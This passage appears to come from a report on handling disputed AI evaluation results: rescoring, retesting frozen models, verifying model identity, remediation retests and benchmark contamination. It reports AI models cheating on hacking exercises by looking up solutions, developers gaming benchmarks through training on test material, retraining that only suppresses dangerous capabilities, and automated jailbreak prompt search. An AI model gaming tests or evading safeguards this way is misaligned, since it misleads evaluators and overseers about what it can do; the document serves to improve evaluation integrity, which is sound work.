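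An evaluator should also avoid rechecking only the answers that the developer contests, because this can bias the score. Suppose an automatic grader marks 100 answers and makes ten mistakes, five in the model's favour and five against it, so the total is right by luck. If the developer contests only the five that hurt it, and wins each time, the new score is five points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by rechecking every answer that the same fault could have affected, whether it helped or hurt the model. On a benchmark that ranks several companies' models, it should recheck the affected answers for every model.

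A developer that inspects the marking could also train on the test questions, because it needs to see a question to argue that its answer was right. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Later training can't distort a rescore of the recorded run, but it can make the disclosed questions unsuitable for a retest. The evaluator could show the developer only the disputed questions and then retire them, or let an outside expert inspect them on the developer's behalf.

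### How to count a run in which the model cheated

Sometimes both sides agree about what happened in every run but disagree about how to count it. In June 2026 METR published estimates of the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

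An evaluator can count a cheated run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success if the answer was right. These rules should give the lowest, middle and highest scores respectively. For example, Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises each, without any instruction about cheating. The models produced the right answer in 210 of 506 attempts. They had cheated in 78 of those 210, and in 167 attempts altogether.

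| Treatment of cheated attempts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Count as a success if the answer was right | 41.5% |
| Leave out every attempt that involved cheating | 38.9% |
| Leave out only the successful attempts that involved cheating | 30.8% |
| Count as a failure | 26.1% |

The researchers report the highest and lowest figures, and the other two can be calculated from their counts. The choice of rule also changes how models compare. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each got 19 of the 23 answers right, but GPT-5.5 got 15 of them without cheating, while Opus 4.8 got 8.

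Counting cheated runs as failures can be unfair when nobody told the model what counted as cheating. Models were free to use web search here. When the researchers repeated the exercises with an instruction not to look up solutions, Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 without cheating, and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Under a harsher warning, they solved 14 and 16 respectively. Each figure comes from a single run of 23 exercises, so small differences mean little, but the first run's score of 8 clearly understated what Opus 4.8 could do without cheating. Rescoring that run could not have shown this, because the transcripts don't show what the model would have done if it had not looked up the answer.

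The best rule also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a model for honest coding work has good reason to count cheated runs as failures. Someone assessing danger may worry more about a model that gets around restrictions, and a score that treats this as inability could mislead them. The developer's preferred rule may depend on whether it wants a high score or a low one.

For these reasons the evaluator should choose the rule before it sees the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means recording the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. The rule has to be specific. CAISI suggests that evaluators might find and discard cheated attempts when these are rare, and automatically mark them as failures when they are common. This is practical, but an evaluator that waits to see how common cheating is will be choosing between two scores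 after the run.

The instructions given to the model can also be at fault. CAISI found that, on one set of hacking exercises, it had not told models to avoid looking up solutions. On another set, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten both instructions. A developer whose model lost marks under the old wording would have had a fair complaint.

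If the evaluator did not set a rule in advance, it can still publish the result under each plausible rule, as METR did. This is less convenient for recipients who want one number, but it shows them how much the result depends on the rule.

### When the test or the analysis is wrong

Evaluators and benchmark operators have made mistakes, some of them large. In March 2026, METR corrected one of its own in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would reduce METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256. The error was in the analysis, so METR could recompute its published estimates without retesting the models.

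OpenAI found a different kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which its own models compete. It published an audit in February 2026, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined the 138 of 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or roughly a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty automatic checks that rejected correct programs.

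This could make a large difference to a strong model's score. A model that solved 400 of the 500 problems would score 80%, but if all 82 faulty problems were among the 100 it failed, leaving them out would raise its score to almost 96%. If the evaluator had kept the model's programs, it would be better still to repair the checks and run them on those programs.

However, OpenAI looked only at problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. Such an audit will find checks that reject good programs but is likely to miss checks that accept bad ones, so correcting only the errors it finds would raise scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which repairing the checks cannot fix. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability and proposed retiring it.

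Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, repaired its test instead. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50, so old and new scores are not directly comparable. An evaluator can re-mark a model's old answer if the error was in the answer key, but has to put the new question to the model if the error was in the question.

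## Retesting the same model

If rescoring cannot settle a dispute, the evaluator can run the unchanged model again in a confirmatory retest. A retest with new questions can also help settle a validity challenge, since a model that scored well because the original questions had leaked should then do worse.

### The procedure

The evaluator and the developer should agree on the procedure before anyone runs the model again. Otherwise each can argue afterwards for whichever choices favour its side. There are five steps:

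1. Fix the model and its settings. The evaluator identifies the frozen copy and records everything else that could affect the answers, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools, its safeguards and how long it may reason.
2. Choose the questions.
3. Write down the decision rule: how far apart the two scores may be, how many retests there will be, and what follows from each outcome.
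4. Run the model.
5. Compare the scores and publish both.

The retest should use the same settings as the first test, except for the one in dispute. If the developer complains that the evaluator's server cut off long inputs, the retest should fix that and change nothing else. An evaluator that also rewrites the prompts will not know which change raised the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to also record which company served the model, because two providers can serve the same model with "materially different capabilities".

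Whether a retest needs new questions depends on the complaint. If the developer objects only to how the evaluator ran the model, the evaluator can reuse the old questions, because a frozen copy of the model, unlike a human candidate, can't remember them from the first test. If the evaluator suspects that the questions leaked, it needs new ones that are about as hard.

The easiest way to get equally hard questions is to write twice as many as the first test needs, divide them at random and reserve one half for the retest. The reserved questions are useful only if they stay secret, so the evaluator should store them separately from the ones it uses. An evaluator that writes the second set later can run several other models on both sets to compare their difficulty. If those models all score about five points lower on the new set, a similar drop by the disputed model probably reflects harder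 questions.

### How close the scores should be

Two runs of the same model rarely give exactly the same score. According to the International Network, answers can vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because of factors such as how a provider batches requests. Fresh questions add more variation, since one set may happen to cover topics the model handles better. The evaluator therefore needs a tolerance band, which is how much the retest score may differ from the first and still confirm it.

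ACT's band appears in *Koza v ACT, Inc* (1999), a Michigan Court of Appeals decision. Kenny Koza scored 19 out of 36 on the ACT in June 1996 and 24 that October. ACT questioned the second score, partly because many of his mathematics and science answers matched those of someone sitting nearby. It offered him a private retest and said it would cancel the 24 if he scored more than three points lower. A 21 would therefore have saved the 24, though it was only two points above his June score. The band had no upper limit, so a higher score could not count against him. Koza sent a written explanation instead of taking the retest.

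An evaluator can calculate a band for a model. Suppose the model answers 46% of 200 questions correctly, and that getting one question right says nothing about whether it will get another right. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A retest on 200 fresh questions has the same standard error, 3.5 points, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. If the model is unchanged, about 95% of retests will score within about 10 points of the first result, so chance could explain a gap smaller than that. A retest score of 40% would give little reason to doubt the first result, but a score of 33% would cast doubt on it.

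A ten-point band is wide. If the developer claims that its model deserved 54% and the retest gives 53%, the original 46% is still confirmed under this rule, although the retest score is much closer to the developer's figure. Enlarging only the retest has a limited effect, because the first score is still uncertain. With 800 questions in the retest, the band shrinks to about 8 points, while 800 questions in both tests would bring it down to about 5.

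Before the first test, the evaluator should therefore decide how many questions it needs. The International Network recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a given size. If the first test has already been run, the evaluator can run a large retest and treat it as a better measurement of the model, but keep reporting the first score.

The band is wider if the questions are related. Suppose the 200 questions cover 40 documents, with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a document will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so the test provides less information than 200 unrelated questions would. If the correlation between answers about the same document is 0.5, the variance triples (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3), and the band widens from about 10 points to about 17.

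The band should be narrower if the evaluator reruns the same questions. If the model always solves 80 of the 200, always fails 96, and has an even chance on the other 24, it will still average 46%, but only those 24 answers will vary between runs. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 1.7 points and the band to about 3.5. An evaluator that kept the 10-point band could miss a real fault in one of the runs. It can estimate the right band by running the model several times on each question, which the International Network recommends.

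An evaluator that questioned a score because it was surprisingly high has another reason to be lenient. Such a score is probably partly due to luck, so it will tend to fall on a retest even if nothing was improper about the first result. The calculations above do not account for this.

### The number of retests

A developer that can keep asking for retests will eventually pass one by luck. Suppose a model needs 50% to pass but would get only 46% of all possible questions right. It has about a 14% chance of passing a test of 200 questions. With three tests on fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.856<sup>3</sup>, or about 37%, and with five it is over 50%.

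| Number of tests | Chance that at least one is a pass | Chance that the combined score is a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 37% | 3% |
| 5 | 54% | Under 1% |

In the last column, the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance and combines all the answers into one score. More testing then makes a wrong pass less likely. The problem therefore comes from keeping only the best result, and a limit on retests matters most when a single pass is enough.

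The same reasoning applies to hazard tests, where a developer might prefer to keep the lowest of several scores. A limit on retests in one evaluator's contract does not stop a developer from hiring five evaluators and publicising the most favourable report. Preventing that would require the developer to disclose every test it commissioned.

### How drug and doping laboratories retest

Drug manufacturers must test each batch before selling it, and may have to throw away a batch that fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some firms repeated a failed test until the batch passed and then disregarded the failure. In its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and objects to it as unscientific.

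A federal court in New Jersey considered retesting in *U.S. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993). The government argued that a batch failed whenever a single test result fell outside the specification. Barr, a maker of generic drugs, argued that a batch failed only once further tests had confirmed the result. The court rejected the government's view and accepted retesting as part of an investigation into what had gone wrong. But it held that a firm's procedure had to set a point at which the firm would stop testing and judge the batch. The court set no fixed number of retests, but noted that three passes in four tests, or five in six, would not be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, while seven in eight might be.

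Under the current guidance, which is not legally binding, firms should also set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not change it based on the results. The retest should use material from the original sample, and it is often important that a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, carry it out.

If the laboratory clearly made an error, the retest result replaces the first one, though the laboratory keeps the original data. If it finds no error, the FDA sees no scientific basis for discarding a failing result because a later test passed, and the firm must report all the results and consider them together.

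Retests can still outweigh a failed first test. In one FDA example, a drug should contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with the laboratory work or the production process, the firm might conclude that the first result was a fluke and release the batch. In another example, the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak.

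For this reason the FDA tells firms not to average a failed result with later ones. An AI score, however, is already an average over many questions, so combining the scores of several tests is fair if the evaluator planned it from the start. The evaluator should still publish the separate scores. Results of 52% and 54% have the same average as 43% and 63%, but the gap in the second pair suggests that something went wrong in one of the runs.

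The FDA is stricter than ACT, which lets one retest decide the matter. The FDA's approach seems better for hazard tests, where wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do serious harm. An evaluator that gets a reassuring result on a retest should keep reporting the worrying one until it can explain what went wrong in the first test. A simple tolerance band is probably enough for a benchmark operator that only ranks models.

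To deal with change between tests, anti-doping officials divide an athlete's sample into two bottles, A and B, when they collect it, and keep B sealed. Under World Rugby's regulations, the player or World Rugby can request analysis of the B sample after a positive A result. The player or a representative may watch the laboratory open and analyse it, and may request the laboratory's documents on both samples.

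The athlete cannot change what is in the B bottle after giving the sample. A frozen copy of the model can serve the same purpose in AI evaluation, provided that someone sets it aside before the developer learns the result. Unlike a urine sample, the copy is not used up by testing, so only the agreed limit restricts how often the evaluator can retest it.

### Proving that the model is the same

A developer could, even unintentionally, offer a retest under the same product name but give the evaluator access to a different model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version they had. An evaluator that tested GPT-4o before the update and again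 a few days later might have compared two different models.

The same OpenAI model name can lead to many different configurations, even if it includes a date, which is supposed to make it more reliable. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis tested six names, four of which were for versions released on a particular date. They sent the same prompt with the same settings to each name 11,600 times and recorded a code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. Even the most stable name returned 37 different codes, the most common of which accounted for only 18.8% of the answers.

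The study shows that an evaluator cannot use a dated name or this code to prove that the models' abilities stayed the same. It does not show that the abilities changed, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and a new code may reflect a hardware change that has no effect on the answers. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

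Better evidence could come from stored weights, a neutral custodian, secure hardware or statistical checks.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A standard program can reduce the weights file to a short string called a cryptographic hash. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. If the evaluator records the hash at the first test, it can later check that the developer has kept the same file.

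The hash does not show that the developer's servers used that file in either test. It also covers only the weights, while the service people use includes system prompts, filters, search tools and serving software, any of which can affect the result. The evaluator should record hashes of these too, and ideally load the model or watch someone load it.

An independent custodian could store the whole frozen copy of the model and supply it for a retest. This would stop a developer from altering or deleting the copy, but the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable, and each extra copy must also be protected from theft. The custodian would also need the right hardware and software to run the model.

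A cheaper option is for the custodian to keep only the hashes while the developer keeps the weights. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests something similar for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. He prefers that an independent body hold the list of approved models, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. An AI evaluation contract could let the first result stand if the developer cannot produce a file with the matching hash. That would give the developer a reason to keep the file when it dislikes the result. If the developer likes the result but the evaluator doubts it, the contract should instead cancel the result when the developer cannot produce the file.

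**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The processor measures what is loaded there and signs the measurement, which outsiders can check. This connects the stored file to the answers, which a hash alone cannot do. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the developer's model and the auditor's questions are both loaded into such an area. The processor runs the benchmark and signs the results, which then go into a public registry. The developer does not have to show the auditor the model, and the auditor does not have to show the developer the questions, so the developer also has less opportunity to train on them.

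The prototype used Llama-3.1, an open model, so it does not show what the method would cost for the largest commercial models. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the key-management systems the method would need at commercial scale do not yet exist for AI. Bicakci is more optimistic, and points out that Microsoft already offers a commercial service of this kind. But he accepts that users must trust the chip manufacturer, and that a government with detailed knowledge of the chips might be able to forge a statement. Attestation also depends on the developer's cooperation and cannot show that the test was good.

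**Statistical checks on a hosted model.** An evaluator that can reach the model only over the internet can ask it a set of identifying questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. The comparison must allow for harmless randomness, which also changes the answers. Researchers have developed methods for this, mostly to catch companies that resell access to a well-known model and secretly substitute a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a third of the audited Llama services departed from the original weights.

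*KBF* (2026) checks a model's identity using numerical facts that the model only just knows, since these differ from one model to another. The method caught all 155 substitutions that its developers tried and raised no false alarms. Of 28 resold services they tested, 7 were inconsistent with the model the seller claimed to offer. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for services that substitute another model only part of the time. Its test could detect a substitution rate of 10% with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and met its criterion for false alarms on all 26 honest services checked.

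These results are weaker when a seller tries to disguise the substitute. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports a method that detected a disguised model 81% of the time when the models were closed, and 90% to 100% when the researchers ran the models themselves. The method wrongly flagged a genuine model about 6% of the time.

A developer is even harder to check than a reseller. An auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service, but in a disputed retest the evaluator doubts the official service itself. The evaluator therefore has to collect the identifying answers during the first test. Most of these methods are also designed to distinguish one model from another, but a developer might retrain the same model on a few hundred questions like those in the test, which might hardly change its answers to unrelated factual questions.

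Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a developer that recognises the identifying questions can also train the new version to answer them as the old one did. They recommend keeping some questions private, changing them over time and making the requests look like ordinary traffic. This makes cheating harder, but they still consider statistical checks unsuitable as proof against a developer with a motive to hide a change. For an important dispute, the evaluator should insist on attested hardware or a copy of the model that the evaluator or a custodian can run. Statistical checks are more useful for warning that the model may have changed by accident.

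### Who should run it and who should pay

ACT's retests are free, and ACT selects the staff who supervise them. Not charging is reasonable when the test taker has little money and did not ask for the review. An AI evaluator should likewise pay for the retest if it doubts a result that the developer is content with.

Who runs the retest matters more when the developer disputes the result. The original team knows the software and can start quickly, but it may repeat its own mistake and has some interest in confirming its first result. A different evaluator avoids these problems, but if it uses its own software, it could get a different score for reasons unrelated to the dispute. A sensible compromise is to have the second evaluator run the first one's code and check the settings independently. Someone from the developer could watch the setup, as an athlete can watch the opening of the B sample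 in a doping test, but should not see the fresh questions.

The developer could pay a fee for a retest, fixed in advance, and get it back from the original evaluator if the retest shows the evaluator made an error. This would discourage weak complaints and give evaluators a reason to be careful. But it would give the original evaluator a financial interest in the outcome, so somebody else should run the retest and receive the same payment whatever the score. Small developers might not be able to afford the fee, which is one argument for a shared reserve fund.

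A retest also takes time, which an evaluator may not have before a model's release. An evaluator with a frozen copy of the model can retest it after release and correct the public record, but by then the developer will already have acted on the first result.

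## Retesting after the developer has retrained the model

After an evaluator reports a problem, the developer may train the model further, add a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions, and then ask for a new test. This remediation retest checks whether the new version still has the problem.

A higher score after retraining does not show whether the first score was too low. Suppose a model scores 46% on a coding test. The developer complains that the score is too low and retrains the model for two weeks. The model then scores 62% on a second test. The developer may claim that this proves the first score was too low, and the evaluator may reply that retraining improved the model.

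A remediation retest shows whether the present model is acceptable, but not whether the first result was right. Similarly, when a car fails an inspection, goes to a garage and then passes, the owner knows that it is roadworthy now but not whether the first inspector made a mistake.

A company choosing a model today mostly cares about the version it would use, but a court considering harm that the old version did in March needs to know about the old version. Both the developer and the evaluator may have reasons to treat a retest of the new version as if it settled the dispute about the old one. The developer can claim that a pass shows the original result was wrong, while the evaluator can use the pass to avoid admitting an error.

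### Testing the old and new versions together

If the evaluator has a frozen copy of the old version, it can answer both questions by giving the old and new versions the same fresh items. It should also run the new version on the original questions. Suppose again that the first score was 46%, and that the two sets of questions are equally hard. The evaluator might find any of these patterns:

| Old version, fresh questions | New version, original questions | New version, fresh questions | Likely explanation |
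|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 63% | 62% | The first score was right, and the model has improved |
| 61% | 62% | 62% | The first score was too low, and the model has hardly changed |
| 47% | 73% | 48% | The first score was right, and the new version has learned the original questions |

Real results will often be less clear, because of chance error and because a developer may both improve a model and expose it to some of the questions. But this comparison is still much more informative than a single new score. It requires three runs instead of one, but that is usually cheaper than a long argument about what the new score means.

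Without a frozen copy of the original model, the evaluator can still test the retrained one. The evaluator should then publish the new score beside the old one and state that nobody has checked the old score. Replacing the old score would suggest that the retest had corrected it.

### Why retraining differs from studying

Retraining can be an honest way to fix a weakness revealed by an evaluation. If a coding test shows that a model is weak in an older programming language, the developer can train it on more code in that language, and customers will benefit.

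A developer can often retrain a model on a narrow set of examples within days, much faster than a person can study. An evaluator therefore can't assume, as testing agencies do, that ability is stable between tests.

Developers can also aim their training more precisely than a student preparing for an algebra test, who will probably have to learn some algebra. A developer can generate thousands of examples that closely resemble the disputed questions and train the model until it answers that kind of question well.

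A developer that has the questions can store exact copies of them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, whose takers have limited memories and are unlikely to memorise or widely share its contents. But an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the full text of every question to the developer's servers. The developer may log the questions, and they may later enter the training data even if nobody intended to cheat.

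Finally, unlike a student retaking an exam, a developer can try many versions. It can train 20 variants of the model, test them all on its own imitation of the evaluator's test and submit the one that does best.

Training on the test questions is clearly improper and training on the general skill is clearly fine, but it is hard to say whether a developer may train on reworded test questions or on new questions of the same narrow type. The evaluator usually can't inspect the training data, so it is more practical to test whether the improvement carries over to new questions written by people who did not help prepare that data. Some of these questions should differ in format from the original test.

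### How a pass can mislead

The simplest problem is that the model has learned some of the answers. A model that would get 46% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to half of the old ones will score 73% on the old test. Memorisation explains the last pattern in the table above.

Retraining can also improve the tested behavior and make the model worse at something else. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model helps people break into computer systems. The developer trains it to refuse, and it passes the retest. But it may now refuse to help a hospital technician repair a security flaw. A retest that repeats only the hacking questions will not reveal this, and the developer may not notice until customers complain.

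Retraining may suppress a dangerous capability without removing it. The model then still has the relevant knowledge but no longer shows it in response to the kind of question on the test. Someone might recover it by asking differently, switching off the safeguards or training the model a little more.

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, developed AILuminate to measure how well chatbots resist requests for harmful or undesirable content. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a related study by PRISM Eval, a company that automatically searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The study provides some evidence of how much a prompt's wording can matter. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. A model that looks fairly safe against a fixed list of prompts may therefore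 be much less safe against someone who adapts them.

A model can also pass because it has become less competent. In a pilot study of models that take both images and text, Ghosh and colleagues found that some openly available systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the harmful request instead of recognising and rejecting it. Such a model might become dangerous again once its developer improved its general understanding.

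For a hazard test, the evaluator should vary the prompts, test the model with its safeguards off if possible, and check whether a little further training brings the hazardous capability back. If the evaluator cannot recover the capability, that is reassuring, but someone else might still be able to.

Suppression may still be good enough if customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, because they may be unable to retrain it or remove its filters. They can do both if the developer publishes the weights. The same retest result should therefore reassure a recipient less when the weights are published, and the report should describe how people will get access to the model.

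### Repeated feedback on the same questions

A developer that never sees the questions can still learn about them from its scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit answers to a fixed test and see their score each time.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a participant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 200 yes-or-no questions. She submits 50 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, but by luck some get 53% and others 47%. She keeps the sets that scored above 50% and reverses every answer in the sets that scored below it, so each set is now right slightly more than half the time. She then answers each question by a majority vote among the 50 sets, which combines their slight advantages. Her final answers score about 65% on this test, although she would still score only 50%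 on new questions.

With *k* earlier submissions and *n* questions, the inflation in this example is about 0.3 × √(*k*/*n*), until the score gets close to 100%. The table shows what pure guessing can achieve.

| Earlier submissions | Score on a 200-question test | Score on a 2,000-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 52% |
| 50 | 65% | 55% |
| 500 | 90% | 65% |

Blum and Hardt observe the same square-root growth in the error of the ordinary leaderboard at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions. A developer would not submit random answers, but it might make 50 small changes to its training and keep each one that raised the score. Some of those changes will have raised the score only by luck and would not help on a different test.

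This is close to a worst case. Blum and Hardt examined real submissions to a Kaggle competition and found that few participants had overfitted to the test at the expense of real performance. A developer that makes two or three honest repairs is unlikely to gain much from the scores alone.

Detailed feedback is far more dangerous, because if the evaluator marks each of the 200 answers as right or wrong, the developer knows the whole answer key after one submission. But the developer may need some detail to fix the problem. A good compromise is to explain the failure in general terms and provide separate practice examples. AILuminate, for example, has hidden prompts for the test and practice prompts for developers.

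#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives the participant less information. If a new score beats the previously reported best by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the margin is five percentage points. A first version that scores 46% is reported as 45%. A second version scores 49%, but the Ladder reports 45% again because the improvement is too small. A third version scores 52%, which is more than five points above 45%, so the reported score becomes 50%. Because the developer never sees small changes in its score, it cannot learn from the ones that are due to luck.

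The proof relies on the developer learning little from the replies to its submissions. With a five-point margin, the reported score can rise at most about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits, and every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. This limits how many different sequences of replies the developer could receive, and therefore how many different versions it could end up submitting across all those sequences. Blum and Hardt can then bound the chance that any of these versions gets a badly misleading score.

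The largest likely error is of the order of (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The advantage over an ordinary leaderboard is large only if there are many submissions. If one ignores constant factors, the formulas suggest that keeping the error to five points would take this many questions:

| Submissions | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
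| 50 | 20,000 | 31,000 |
| 5,000 | 2 million | 68,000 |

These figures are rough, and the Ladder did much better in practice than its worst-case guarantee. When Blum and Hardt attacked both systems, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. But the guarantee is of little use to an evaluator who has 200 questions and a developer who wants three retests.

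*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the method, so that the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup> instead of 1/*n*<sup>1/3</sup>, and doubling the number of questions reduces it by about 24% instead of 21%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a participant has several accounts, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator that limits retests should therefore count a developer and its subsidiaries and partners as one party.

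Another disadvantage of the Ladder is that it tracks the best version so far, so it repeats the earlier score if the newest version is worse. This matters more in a remediation retest than in a competition, because a customer about to use the newest version would be misled. The evaluator could use the Ladder to give the developer feedback during the repair, then test the final version once on fresh questions. Kaggle similarly shows participants their scores on one part of the test and uses another part for the final ranking.

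### Recent evidence of contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or material close to them, have entered a model's training data. Researchers have found many signs of it but disagree about how to measure it. None of the following studies covers a developer that retrained after a dispute.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured how much a developer can gain from training on material that resembles the test. They studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having members of the public compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. When Arena data's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

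Changing only the training data produced a large gain. Some of that gain may help ordinary users, since the Arena's questions also come from real people, but the result does not show how much. Singh and colleagues interpret it as a sign that developers can adapt to the Arena without improving their models in general. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, although they disclose this and describe their data in detail.

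Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for contamination in models whose training data they could not see. They took 100 questions from a public multiple-choice benchmark. In the control condition, one copy of a model relayed each question as completely as possible to a second copy, which answered it. In the other conditions, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. The answering copy saw only their combined output.

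Several models consistently did better with damaged questions, by differing amounts, which should not happen if a model has to work out the answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments together triggered recall of training material.

This evidence is indirect. Several copies working on a question may preserve information that a single copy loses, or may introduce hints while rewording the question. Song and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility but expect its effect to be small. The experiment also used only 100 questions and tested each model under several conditions, so one condition could exceed the control by chance. An evaluator could reasonably use the method to decide which scores to investigate, but should not cancel a score on this basis alone.

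Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier audits that found an overlap of more than 45% on question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from a well-known multiple-choice benchmark 57% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but luck can hardly explain so large a difference. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures show that contamination is an old problem but don't measure how bad it is in current models.

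Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, consider leakage and contamination the most important problem in evaluating generative AI. They recommend learning from competitions, whose organisers have long dealt with deliberate cheating. Their advice seems especially sensible for a remediation retest, because the developer knows what the test is about and has a strong reason to pass.

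### Safeguards and their costs

Fresh questions are the best protection against a model that has learned the old ones, but they are expensive, especially if only experts can write them. If the questions pass through the developer's servers, the evaluator can safely use each set only once, so the number of sets in reserve limits the number of trustworthy retests.

An evaluator could reduce the cost by replacing only some of the questions each time. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a benchmark that would retire and replace a fixed fraction of its questions in every round. It could release retired questions for research, but would never use a published question for a new score.

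Replacing only some of the test questions is risky if the evaluator reports only the total score. Suppose the evaluator replaces 50 of 200 questions, and the model has learned the answers to the other 150. If the model gets 46% of the new questions right, it still scores 86.5% overall. The evaluator should report the scores on old and new questions separately and base its decision on the new ones.

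Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the face-recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses secret test data and often keeps it secret after an evaluation ends. NIST publishes detailed results, and people trust it as a neutral government body. A small private evaluator lacks that reputation, so it may need an outside expert to inspect its questions.

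A limit on submissions reduces what a developer can learn from repeated scores. Kaggle limits how often participants can resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time and publishing every score.

A strict limit on retests can hurt an honest developer whose first repair only partly worked. To avoid this, the evaluator can allow unlimited practice on separate questions but few official retests, and set the number of retests according to the size of the test. In the guessing example, gaining about five points took five earlier submissions on a 200-question test and about 50 on a 2,000-question test.

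Marker strings are much cheaper. The evaluator puts a unique, meaningless sequence of characters in every file of test questions, and developers remove any document containing it from their training data. If a model can later reproduce the sequence, it was probably trained on one of the files. Marker strings mainly guard against accidental training on the questions, because a dishonest developer can delete the marker and keep the question. They also miss some accidents, since someone may copy a question to a website without the marker.

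The evaluator can also make the developer promise not to keep test inputs or train on them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This is easy to write into a contract, although the developer may have to change systems that routinely store requests to detect misuse. The promise is hard to verify from outside. If a new version scores better on exposed questions than on fresh ones by an unusually large margin, the evaluator would have reason to suspect a breach, and the contract could then let it inspect the logs and training data. For very important tests, it is safer to run the model where the developer cannot see the questions.

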